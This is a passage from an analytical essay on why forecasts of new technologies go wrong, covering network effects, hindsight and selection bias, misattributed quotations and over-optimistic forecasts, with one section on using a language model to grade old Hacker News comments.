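Electronic mail is a good example of a product with network effects that people underrated. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began building the ARPANET in 1969 so that research centres could use each other's computers. DARPA estimated that duplicated work between centres more than doubled the national cost of creating and maintaining software. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), the project's own report by the firm that designed the network's switching computers, calls the popularity of network mail the "largest single surprise" of the program. The planners had hoped that programs on one computer would call programs on another, but that use grew more slowly.

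Email's popularity came as a surprise, although the idea was not new. The Computer History Museum's *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) dates the first computer-based email program to August 1965 and lists email among the reasons offered in October 1967 for building the ARPANET. So at least some people had thought of the right use before the network existed, but they could not have known how much its users would come to depend on email.

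The ARPANET was also an unusually easy place for email to reach critical mass. For a long time DARPA provided the network free to its research contractors, and in Rohlfs's model a price near zero makes the critical mass close to zero. The first users already formed a community, and they travelled so much that they were hard to reach by telephone. Bolt Beranek and Newman describe officials whose desks were covered with pink slips for missed calls. An observer who saw email succeed there might reasonably have wondered whether it would spread among people who had to pay for their own terminals and whose friends had none.

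In 1981, Bolt Beranek and Newman correctly predicted that network mail would "sweep the country", though not overnight, because people needed terminals first. The company also admitted that the reasons for its success were easy to see "by hindsight". The ARPANET's planners, like Marconi with radio, had misjudged what people would use their invention for.

### Mobile phones and the McKinsey figure

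According to a popular story, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T around 1980 that there would be only 900,000 mobile phones in 2000. Versions of the story differ on what area the forecast covered and who made it. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* applies it to the United States, which had 109 million users by 2000. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* applies it to the whole world, as The Economist did in 1999. Sheth and Sisodia, business professors writing in about 1994, credit the US forecast to AT&T's own Bell Labs and don't mention McKinsey.

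None of these accounts reproduces the original study. The oldest one suggests that the number was a forecast for the United States and came from inside AT&T, though McKinsey may have had some part in it. AT&T gave its cellular business to the regional Bell companies as part of the break-up of the Bell System, so the usual moral, that the forecast persuaded AT&T to abandon mobile phones, is too simple.

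Other forecasts of the time were just as low, so the story represents the period accurately even if the attribution is wrong. RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999) reports that many early estimates put the number of US subscribers in 1990 below one million. The industry passed a million less than four years after its commercial launch in October 1983. In 1993, while people in the industry were joking about those estimates, analysts forecast 25 million subscribers by 1997. The FCC, the US regulator, cites an industry count that reached 25 million by February 1995.

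International forecasts were also too low. Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, compared trade press forecasts from 1991 and 1992 with what happened. Three firms had expected Europe to have between 11.5 and 20 million cellular subscribers in 2000, but it had more than 19 million by the middle of 1995. Another forecaster expected the market to grow by 15% a year, but it grew by almost 49%. Kelly also listed five new forecasts for the world in 2000, which ranged from 200 million to 350 million subscribers. The actual number was about 740 million.

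These errors are large and nearly all in the same direction, but network effects are probably not the main reason for them. The first person to buy a mobile phone could already call anyone with an ordinary telephone. Mobile phones joined a century-old network, so they hardly had to reach a critical mass of their own. The forecasters mostly missed how cheap the phones would become and how many ordinary people would then want one. A phone cost $2,500 in 1984, according to Fortune's *When cell phones were a hot new industry* (2020). Ten years later, Sheth and Sisodia found basic models for less than $100, and many companies were giving them away with a contract. Kelly also credits competition between operators, digital technology and tariffs designed for people who made few calls.

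Shared standards did help, in a way that resembles an indirect network effect. Italy and Germany each started with a system unpopular abroad, which kept production small. Their markets grew quickly only after they adopted standards that other countries also used.

Some observers expected a boom from the start. Fortune's 1984 article described the prospect of a "cellular explosion", though it also warned that lots could go wrong. A much earlier forecast was too optimistic about timing. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* recounts that in 1945 the head of the FCC, J. K. Jett, said that millions of Americans would soon be using "handie-talkies" and that licensing them would not be difficult. The government did not allocate radio frequencies for cellular service until 1982.

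### Krugman's fax machine

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the magazine Red Herring that the growth of the internet would slow drastically. He expected it to be clear by 2005 or so that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. People now quote this as a classic failure to appreciate network effects. Krugman later said that he had been trying to be provocative, not make a careful forecast.

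Krugman did consider network effects. He mentioned the popular rule that a network's value grows with the square of its users, and rejected it because "most people have nothing to say to each other". This is true, and a good reason to doubt that the ten-millionth fax machine adds much for someone who already faxes everyone they deal with. But it concerns only the direct effect. Two people with nothing to say to each other can still use the same shop, encyclopedia or search engine, and every new internet user gave someone a slightly better reason to build one. The fax machine had very little of this indirect effect.

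The number of internet users rose from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005. Krugman's prediction that the internet's effect on the economy would be "no greater than the fax machine's" didn't specify a measure, so it is harder to say exactly how wrong he was about that, but few people would now defend the comparison.

### The Picturephone

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and a camera, is the best-known case of the opposite error. AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago the same year. A three-minute call between booths cost between $16 and $27, and very few people made one. AT&T kept developing the device for offices and eventually homes. In 1969 Julius Molnar, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the opportunity to the one Bell had had with the telephone itself.

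AT&T began commercial Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in the summer of 1970, with 38 sets at eight companies, at $160 a month per set. Its executives expected 100,000 sets by 1975 and a million by 1980. Chicago, the next city, had only about 450 sets at the peak in 1973, even though AT&T charged less there. The company gave up on the service later in the decade, after spending several hundred million dollars.

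These forecasters can't have overlooked network effects. According to Schmalensee, people in the telephone industry seem to have understood them from its earliest days, and the telephone's history may well have made executives more confident that a slow start did not matter. Rohlfs was working at Bell Labs when the Picturephone failed, and his 1974 paper used the launch of a video service as its main example.

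His model allows two explanations for the failure. The Picturephone may have had a large potential market but never reached critical mass. Or its price may have been so high compared with the value of seeing the other person that no number of users would have been enough, as happens at prices above 0.25 in the simple version of the model. Sales data alone can't show which explanation is right, because in both cases a few people try the product and then drop it.

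The second explanation seems more likely for the 1970s. The first customers were companies whose employees already talked to each other, and AT&T could put sets on both ends of those calls. If seeing a colleague's face had been worth $160 a month, some of these companies should have kept their sets regardless of whether anyone else in Pittsburgh had one.

Concluding in 1975 that people did not want video calls would also have been a mistake. By 2011 Schmalensee had software for two video services on his computer and no reason to care which would become more popular, because he could use either. People had bought computers, and later phones, for other purposes, so a video call cost them almost nothing extra. At a price of 0.01, the critical mass in the simple model is about 1%. Molnar was right that people would one day make video calls routinely, but his company's forecast was wrong by decades.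 AT&T's dedicated network and equipment played no part in the eventual success of video calling.

### How fast a network's value grows

Anyone who includes network effects in a forecast has to estimate how large they are. The best-known rule for doing so comes from Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers. A network of *n* users contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 users make 45 pairs and 20 users make 190. Around 1980 Metcalfe had a sales slide that showed the cost of a network rising in proportion to *n* and its value in proportion to *n*². The two lines cross at the critical mass. He used the slide to persuade customers who were disappointed with their small trial networks to buy bigger ones. The writer George Gilder named the rule "Metcalfe's law" in 1993, and during the internet boom people used it to justify high valuations for companies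 with many users and little revenue.

Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly attacked the rule in "Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong" (2006). Their main objection was Krugman's, that not all connections are equally valuable. They suggested that if a person ranks all their contacts by importance, the second is worth about half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The value of the network to that person is then

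1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

which grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*. With *n* users, the total is proportional to *n* log *n*. The difference is enormous for a large network. If it grows from one million users to 100 million, Metcalfe's rule multiplies its value by 10,000, but *n* log *n* multiplies it by only about 133.

They also argued from how companies behave. If a network with nine million users connects to one with a million, Metcalfe's rule implies that each side gains nine trillion new links, so both should be equally eager to connect. Under *n* log *n*, the small network's users gain about 2.4 times as much as the large one's. Large internet providers do often refuse to exchange traffic free of charge with small ones, which fits *n* log *n* better. Katz and Shapiro had reached a similar conclusion from a different model, in which firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility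 even when it would make people better off overall. But their result doesn't depend on the logarithm, and large firms may refuse to connect for other reasons, so the refusals are only modest evidence for *n* log *n*.

Later tests on company data favoured Metcalfe's rule. In 2013 he fitted it to ten years of Facebook's history, using revenue to measure value, and found a good match. Xing-Zhou Zhang, Jing-Jie Liu and Zhi-Wei Xu extended the test in 2015 to Tencent, the Chinese social media company. They compared four rules, including *n* log *n*, and Metcalfe's *n*² fitted both companies best.

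These tests probably did not measure a network effect. Facebook's revenue came mainly from advertisers, and the company got much better at selling advertisements over those ten years, so its revenue per user could have risen even if the service had become no more useful to anyone. Users and revenue both grew almost every year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of time. Zhang, Liu and Xu also found that both companies' costs grew with the square of their number of users. On Metcalfe's slide, a network's value exceeds its cost after a certain size because cost grows more slowly than value. If both grow at the same rate, getting bigger does not guarantee that value will overtake cost.

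Under the *n* log *n* rule, a person's ten best contacts provide about 39% of the value that a thousand would, so a product can be useful to a small group long before most people have heard of it. The rule also gives forecasters less reason to expect a successful product's value to grow very rapidly later.

### Two outcomes instead of one

Network effects make forecasts more uncertain, but more so for some products than others. In Katz and Shapiro's model, where some buyers want the product even if nobody else has it, there is only one possible level of total sales if all brands are compatible, but several outcomes are possible if they are not. A forecaster should therefore be less worried about critical mass if a product is useful to a single person, if it can join an existing network, as mobile phones did, or if its makers agree on a standard, as some makers of AI tools have. A product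 can still fail after reaching critical mass. MySpace had a large network but lost most of its users because they could easily join Facebook without giving anything up first.

Network effects also do not always raise the expected level of use. Consider a product with no network effect that is worth *t*/2 to a person whose interest is *t*, however many others have it. At a price of 0.16, the 68% of people with an interest of at least 0.32 buy it. At the same price, Rohlfs's product ends up with either 80% of the population or no users. Its expected use is higher only if its chance of getting past the critical mass is more than 85%, and few new products have a chance that good. If the chance is one in two, expected use is 40%, although actual use will settle at either 80% or zero.

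## The view that hindsight and selection create the pattern

People compile lists of missed technologies after the outcome is known, when it seems more obvious than it did beforehand. They also choose the cases because of how they turned out, which causes *selection bias*. On this view, hindsight and selection would produce a record with many foolish-looking dismissals even if observers had judged new technologies reasonably well.

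### Readers who knew the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in the 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted in 2003. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that gave one of four possible endings as the true one, so most of these students received false information. Fischhoff then asked all the students how likely each ending had been, judging by the facts in the passage.

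| Ending of the war | Average estimate by students who did not know the ending | Average estimate by students who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to students who believed it had happened, whether or not it really had. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for 24 comparisons in all. Believing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

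Students who believed different endings also disagreed about which facts were important. The passage said that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. A second set of students rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won, and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Something similar probably happens with old technologies. Someone who knows that the telephone succeeded will notice the early calls that worked, while someone who thought it had failed would notice the crackling line and the leaking battery.

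Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four very similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. A third Gurkha victory would be a good reason to put their chances above 50%. The mistake is to think one would have given the higher estimate before learning the outcome.

Fischhoff tested for this mistake by asking new students, who had all read an ending, to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who didn't know it. The Gurkha war was an exception, with an average rise of only about one point. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not read an ending, and the rise was 8.7 points. Grading an old forecast is a similar task, since the grader has to imagine what a well-informed person could have believed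 at the time.

Later studies usually found a smaller effect than these figures might suggest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to roughly 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues also found a smaller effect for real events, which include technological developments, than for almanac questions.

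Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12, which they take as a sign that the original is hard to replicate. Many other studies have found hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but it seems too small to make a sensible forecast look ridiculous by itself.

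### Predictions that people misremember

Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember their own forecasts. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, they asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same for Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that May, with possible outcomes such as an agreement on a joint space program. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their original estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

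Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, report that about three-quarters of the students tended to overestimate, when recalling their predictions, the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events students believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which chance could easily explain.

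A similar shift would make a reasonable forecaster look too pessimistic. Suppose the evidence in 1990 gave a new product a 20% chance of mass use, a forecaster said 20%, and the product succeeded. If hindsight adds Fischhoff's average of about 11 points, a later grader will think the evidence supported about 31% and judge the forecaster too cautious.

Hindsight bias hides dismissals by people who made no public forecast. Someone who privately thought in 1995 that the internet was a fad may now remember having expected it to be big. By Fischhoff's account, events that students had called extremely unlikely in their written predictions about Nixon's trips happened more often than those predictions implied. When the students later recalled their predictions, they remembered having called hardly any of these events extremely unlikely. Hindsight can therefore make dismissals seem rarer than they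 were, even as it makes the recorded ones look more foolish.

Hindsight also makes failures look obvious. People who know that the Picturephone failed can easily find reasons why AT&T should have expected it to, such as the price. So hindsight bias doesn't explain very well why the popular lists contain more people who expected too little than too much. The weaker result for events that did not happen might account for a small part of the difference, but selection seems a much better explanation.

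Graders can't correct for hindsight bias just by knowing about it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Before looking up an outcome, a grader could read what sceptics and enthusiasts wrote at the time. This is harder for the telephone, because every grader already knows how it turned out.

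### Where the famous quotations come from

Several of the best-known dismissals are fabricated, misquoted or poorly documented. The most popular, usually dated to 1943, is attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM: "I think there is a world market for about five computers." In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, asked the public for help in tracing it. The earliest version he had found was in *Facts and Fallacies*, a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. IBM says that people misunderstood a speech that Watson's son, also called Thomas, gave to stockholders in April 1953. The younger Watson said that IBM had taken its plans for one machine, the 701, to about 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. IBM had underestimated demand, but only for one model on one sales trip.

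Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, made a genuine remark that is almost as bad as the popular quotation. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) quotes him as saying in 1946 that "one machine would suffice" for all the problems of the whole country. Rosenberg's account of the elder Watson's doubts in 1949 doesn't depend on the popular quotation either.

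According to the usual story, Ken Olsen, president of the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), told a conference in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". In *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (2016), the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole reports that the editors of the 1984 book that popularized the line got it from David Ahl in 1982. Ahl had once proposed that DEC sell a personal computer, and in another account from 1984, Olsen makes the remark at the company meeting about that proposal.

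Olsen called the quotation ridiculous in 2000 and said that he had used computers at home almost from the start. He said he had doubted that anyone would want a computer to control everything in the house. By then Olsen had an obvious interest in saying this, and Ahl had a grievance, so it is hard to know which of them to believe. O'Toole also found an apparent quotation from Business Week in 1983, though at the time he had seen it only as a search result, in which Olsen predicts that the personal computer will "fall flat on its face in business" because office workers want to share files. If it is authentic, this is a much clearer dismissal, and it gives a reason that someone could have checked, since a way of linking the machines would have removed the objection.

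Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, found no basis for the story that a US patent commissioner, usually named as Charles Duell, declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". In his report for that year, Duell asked Congress to help improve the patent system and recorded about 3,000 more patents than the year before. People had also attributed the idea to an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, but Sass found that he didn't believe it either. Ellsworth wrote in 1843 that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end", but this was a flourish about how fast the number of patents was growing, and in the same report he listed fields in which he expected more of them.

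Sass traced Duell's supposed remark from a 1985 advertising campaign to the 1984 book that also popularized Olsen's remark, and then to a 1981 book, *Facts and Fallacies*. That book, which also contains the early version of Watson's remark, gave no source for Duell's. The sentence does appear in a comic sketch from *Punch's Almanack for 1899*, which Popik reprints in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*. In the sketch, an office boy says it to explain why his employer needs no clerk to examine patents.

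The Western Union memo is also a fabrication, though it concerns a real decision. In it, a committee of the telegraph company rejects Bell's telephone in 1876 because the idea of putting one in every city is "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text before 1968, when the engineer Richard Levine published it in an engineering journal. Levine later said he had combined two versions already in circulation. Most versions address the memo to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but Depew was a railway lawyer. Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Spain still presented the text as genuine in 2019.

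Western Union's actual president, William Orton, does seem to have turned down an offer of Bell's patents. The price usually quoted, $100,000, comes only from a 1915 recollection by Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson. Depew wrote in 1924 that when he was considering investing in the telephone, Orton told him it was worthless "except as a toy". But Orton added that if the device had any value, Western Union already owned a rival patent and could take the business away from Bell. Orton also disliked Bell's main backer, who had fought Western Union in Congress. The company's own investigator reported that Bell's patent was valid and advised buying it, according to *The Holding of the Business*, a chapter from a history of the telephone. Western Union instead hired Thomas Edison and others to design competing telephones, and started producing them the following year.

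American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* says Orton is remembered for the worst decision in the history of American business. Orton may well have underestimated the telephone, but Western Union did not dismiss it, since the company paid Edison to build one. He seems mainly to have misjudged whether Western Union could win without Bell's patents.

William Preece's remark about messenger boys, Paul Krugman's about the fax machine, and the mistaken calculations that Arthur C. Clarke collected are all real, so correcting the other stories does not show that dismissals are rare. The corrections do show how strongly people select for stories of foolish dismissals. When the record didn't contain a sufficiently foolish quotation, someone embellished one or made one up, and other people copied it. No one seems to have invented a wise quotation for someone who doubted the Picturephone.

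### The missing denominator

Even a list of authentic but mistaken dismissals is weak evidence of bad judgment without a count of the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 new technologies appear, 20 of which will matter, and observers dismiss half of those 20 and 90% of the other 980. They would make 10 mistaken dismissals and 882 correct ones.

| | Will matter | Will not matter | Total | Share that will matter |
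|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 10 | 882 | 892 | 1.1% |
| Not dismissed | 10 | 98 | 108 | 9.3% |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

In this imaginary world, observers' judgments would be useful to an investor, because a technology they did not dismiss is about eight times as likely to matter as one they did. A historian who studies only the 20 important technologies will still find that observers dismissed half of them, which makes their judgment look poor.

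Someone who studies the technologies that observers took seriously will get a different impression, because 98 of those 108 (91%) come to little. The same observers, using the same judgment, can therefore seem blind or prone to hype, depending on which technologies a writer studies.

The calculation doesn't prove that dismissals are informative in practice. If observers dismissed 90% of the important technologies and 90% of the others, 2% of both the dismissed and the undismissed technologies would matter, so the dismissals wouldn't help predict which ones would. Dismissals are informative only if the two dismissal rates differ, and a collection of successful technologies gives only the rate for important ones.

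A dismissal can be informative and still be a weak reason to ignore a technology. In the example, a technology's chance of mattering falls from 2.0% to 1.1% if observers have dismissed it and rises to 9.3% if they have not. Investigating all 892 dismissed technologies would turn up ten important ones, or about one in 89. That would be worthwhile only if each investigation took little effort compared with the value of finding an important technology.

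### Counts that include the rejects

Filling in such a table with real data requires a full list of candidates, a judgment on each one made before the outcome, and a later check on all of them, including the rejects. Scientific journals come close to providing all three. In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which eventually appeared somewhere. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and manuscripts with low reviewer scores also tended to receive fewer citations. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, roughly the top 2%, 12 of them without review.

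If a journal accepted 6% of its submissions at random, it would reject all of the top 14 about 42% of the time. Rejecting all 14 is therefore not evidence that the editors were prejudiced against the best work. It does suggest that they had little ability to recognize it, although they were fairly good at sorting the rest.

Two other studies also found that rejected papers were cited less on average. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that articles rejected by a journal of social simulation averaged 13.7 citations when other journals published them, compared with 34.4 for the articles it published. Rejection might have caused some of that gap by sending papers to journals with fewer readers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* makes a better comparison by measuring each rejected manuscript against the median paper in the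 journal that finally published it. The rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations, so their new journals' smaller readership can't be the whole explanation.

An editor judges a finished paper, but someone judging a new technology has to guess how much it will improve and what other people will invent to go with it. A paper's citations also arrive within a few years, while the electric motor took decades to change factories.

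A Canadian service for inventors provides the closest thing to such a count for inventions. It assessed more than 12,000 early-stage inventions in just over 20 years, according to Sampson's *A Statistical Assessment of a Process To Evaluate the Commercial Success*. Thomas Åstebro and Derek Koehler collected the outcomes of 559 ideas that the service's experts had rated on 37 attributes. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* reports that the experts' forecasts ranked the ideas roughly correctly by their chance of reaching the market. This is some evidence that people can tell better inventions from worse ones before the outcome is known. But reaching the market is a much lower bar than mattering, and the 559 ideas probably included very few major technologies, perhaps none.

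No comparable count seems to exist for technologies as a whole. One would be difficult to make, because nobody keeps a register of new technologies the way a journal keeps a file of submissions, and most technologies that failed left few opinions to score. There is therefore no measured rate to support either the claim that observers usually dismiss what later matters or the claim that their dismissals are usually sound.

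### Grading by language model

Online discussions preserve many opinions from before the outcome was known, but until recently reading them all would have taken too much work. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a language model to read every front-page article and comment thread from December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. There were 930 articles, 30 for each day of the month, including ones about the announcement of OpenAI, the launch of the design tool Figma and the troubles of the blood-testing company Theranos.

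Karpathy (2025) gives the full instructions in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. For each thread, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking had to find out what had happened since, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and give individual commenters grades such as A+ or F. A program then ranked commenters by their average grade. The job took about an hour and cost about $58.

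The method's advantage is that it includes every front-page item from the chosen month. A front page from 2015 shows what interested people in 2015, so it includes products that later vanished as well as those that succeeded, along with correct dismissals that nobody would put on a list. The front page is still a selection, since a technology that bored everyone at the time would not have reached it, but nobody chose the items by their outcomes.

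The method does not correct for hindsight. The instructions tell the model to use "our benefit of hindsight", and it looks up the outcome before grading. Because the model must pick the most wrong comment in every thread, it may fault a reasonable forecast when there are no unreasonable ones. The letter grades also don't distinguish good estimates from lucky ones, so someone who gave Figma a 10% chance for sensible reasons could get an F. Karpathy presented the project as a fun exercise and does not report checking the grades against human graders or a scoring rule.

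Fischhoff's design would be a good test of such a grader. Researchers could give the model the same thread several times with different endings, some of them false, and measure how much its rating of the reasoning changed. They would need obscure or disguised cases, because a recent model's training data includes what happened to OpenAI. Splitting the job between two models would also help. One could turn each comment into a definite claim with a date and a probability, preferably without access to the outcome, and the other could check whether the claim came true.

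With different instructions, the model could also extract the missing denominator from the same threads. It would list every new product discussed, record whether most commenters dismissed it, and then check which products became widely used by some fixed standard. One month might contain too few important products to give a reliable answer, but grading several years would not cost much at about $58 per month of threads.

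### Forecasts written down in advance

People who think that observers really do underrate new technologies can reasonably reply that hindsight can't change a number printed before the outcome, and that selection can't explain why the number was wrong. The forecasts of mobile phone use that the trade press published in the early 1990s, with names and dates attached, were far too low.

This rules out false memories and fabricated quotations, but it doesn't fully answer the point about selection. Mobile phones are a famous case because they succeeded. A careful forecaster might consider ten new products, each with a one-in-ten chance of reaching 100 million users and a nine-in-ten chance of having none. The forecaster would correctly predict an average of 10 million users for each. If one product succeeds, the ten forecasts add up to the right total, but anyone who looks up the successful product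 will find a forecast that was too low by a factor of ten. The forecasts for the other nine were too high, but few people will look them up.

Selection is a less convincing explanation when forecasters repeat the same error for years. By 1996 the mobile phone industry had more than a decade of low forecasts to learn from, and new forecasts were still far too low. This evidence is not conclusive, because the most successful product of a period will have beaten expectations several times in a row. But after so many low forecasts, forecasters had good reason to raise their estimates, or at least to give wider ranges.

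The reply works best when someone has collected forecasts without regard to how they turned out and then scored all of them, as Bryce's analysts tried to do.

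## The view that observers expect too much, too soon

In the 1980s Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College, checked what had become of products that forecasters had expected to create large new markets. Most had failed to do so. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's 1989 review of his book *Megamistakes*, puts the share of accurate forecasts at only about 20%. Schnaars called most forecasts of growth markets "grossly optimistic", especially those for technological products. On this view, people get excited about a technology that disappoints them far more often than they dismiss one that turns out to be important.

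### Markets that never arrived

In 1966 the engineering company TRW asked 27 leading scientists which future products would offer the greatest business opportunities. According to the Los Angeles Times' 1989 review of *Megamistakes*, the scientists expected a nuclear power plant on the moon in 1980 and robot soldiers doing most of the fighting by 1990. More modest forecasts were also wrong, such as a 1972 prediction that Goodyear's moving pavements would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

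Schnaars drew on dozens of sources, including TRW's study, Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000*, the business press and companies' own research. He had already published a smaller review with Conrad Berenson. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* reports that fewer than one in four of the forecasts they sampled, all from the preceding 20 years, had come true.

Schnaars thought that forecasters fell in love with the technology and forgot to ask who would buy it or whether its benefit justified its price. He thought the Picturephone failed mainly because it was "awesome and amusing but essentially unwanted", rather than because of its cost, as most people believed. An ordinary telephone was good enough for most calls. Forecasters were also too easily swayed by the mood of the time, which in the 1960s was shaped by the space program.

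Influencer Relations, which writes about the firms that sell market forecasts, adds that many forecasters stand to gain from optimism because they promote the technology or sell forecasts to its makers. The research firm IDC overestimated sales of Itanium, a server chip, and repeatedly lowered its forecast over four years. Forecasters can also persistently underestimate a technology, as they did for years with mobile phone use.

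The 20% figure is weaker evidence that observers expect too much than it looks. Collections of growth forecasts mostly cover technologies that somebody already thought promising, and such forecasts have more room to be too high than too low. The observers in the earlier example of 1,000 technologies would also have looked prone to hype, even though they dismissed half of the important ones. Schnaars's count shows that enthusiasm is a poor guide, but not that mistaken enthusiasm is more common than mistaken dismissal. A 20% success rate may even be better than the base rate for new products.

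The Los Angeles Times also objected that some of the failures had nothing to do with markets. TRW's scientists expected vertical take-off aircraft to be as common as luxury cars by 1977, but the aircraft ran into engineering problems that no study of customers would have revealed.

### The computer exception

Schnaars knew of one industry, computing, in which extravagant forecasts kept coming true. In 1962 John Mauchly, one of the designers of ENIAC, predicted that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. His date was only slightly too early. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed Kahn's 1967 predictions and found that about 80% of those about computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half overall.

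Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, examined what people published about computers from the mid-1940s to 1964 to see whether observers had guessed too low or too high. They concluded that experts had failed to foresee the machines' importance only before 1950. Expectations soared after that, but sales soared too, which kept the forecasts from being too high. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* describes the paper's three phases as pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958.

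This is a problem for the dismissal view, because its proponents often cite the computer as an example, yet people really dismissed computers for only a few years. It is also a problem for Schnaars's general advice. Someone who discounted every excited forecast in 1960 by the same amount would have been right about moving pavements but wrong about computers, which mattered more than all the other forecast technologies combined.

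### Forty breakthroughs

Like Schnaars, Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked what became of past forecasts, but he also looked for large markets that the forecasters had missed. He took the 40 "breakthrough" technologies that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, and looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Seven were too vague to check. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion, and 21 had sales below $1 billion.

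Funk then found eight technologies that had passed $10 billion by 2015 without appearing on the magazine's lists. Smartphones were worth $400 billion and cloud computing $175 billion. The editors had therefore expected too much of most of their picks and overlooked larger markets. Funk's explanation is that they paid too much attention to university science, whereas most of the missed technologies were new products and services.

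A list of ten can leave out a technology without dismissing it, though, and Funk chose the eight missed technologies after they had succeeded. He may also have checked too soon. Six of the ten picks from 2001 had sales above $1 billion, but none of those from 2005 did. One of the 2001 picks, natural language processing, had a market of between $1 billion and $5 billion in 2015 and looked like a minor success then, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

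### Horses after the railway

People can also expect too much of a technology by assuming it will quickly replace the one before it. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko gives the example of horses. Supporters and opponents of the early railways both expected trains to replace the horse, but the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, 75 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

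Trains moved goods cheaply between stations and replaced horses over long distances, but horses still had to carry the goods to the station. As railways helped the economy grow, there was more to carry, so the country needed more horses. The railway companies also used horses to move wagons around their yards.

Odlyzko thinks forecasters make the same mistake about travel. For about two centuries, well-informed people have expected better communications to reduce travel, but the two have grown together. People who work from home may travel more in total because they visit clients or make other trips.

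The people who expected the railway to change Britain were right, but they misjudged what it would displace. Odlyzko agrees that forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but adds that wireless telephones, computers, cars and railways all spread more widely than people expected.

### Amara's law

According to a popular saying by Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978. Amara's former colleague Paul Saffo told the writer Matt Ridley that Amara had probably put the idea in a report in the 1960s or 1970s, regarded it as a rule of thumb, and was uncomfortable when people named it after him. Ridley quotes Saffo's account in full in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short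 term but…*.

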